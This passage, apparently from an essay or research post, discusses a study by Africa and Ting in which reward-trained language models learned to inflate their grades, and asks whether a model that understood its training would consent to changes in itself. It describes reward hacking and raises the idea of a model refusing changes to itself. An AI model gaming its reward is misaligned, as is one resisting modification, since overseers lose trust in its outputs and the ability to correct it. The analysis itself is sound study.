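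The language models didn't choose their new habits either. A training procedure strengthened whatever had earned a reward, and judging by present beliefs offers little protection in that kind of learning. None of the models had a chance to inspect a change to itself and refuse it. Africa and Ting's models ended up doing what an ideal reward maximiser would do, but they got there by trial and error. Their inflated grades therefore don't show whether an agent that cared about good summaries, and understood what the training would do to it, would have agreed to it.
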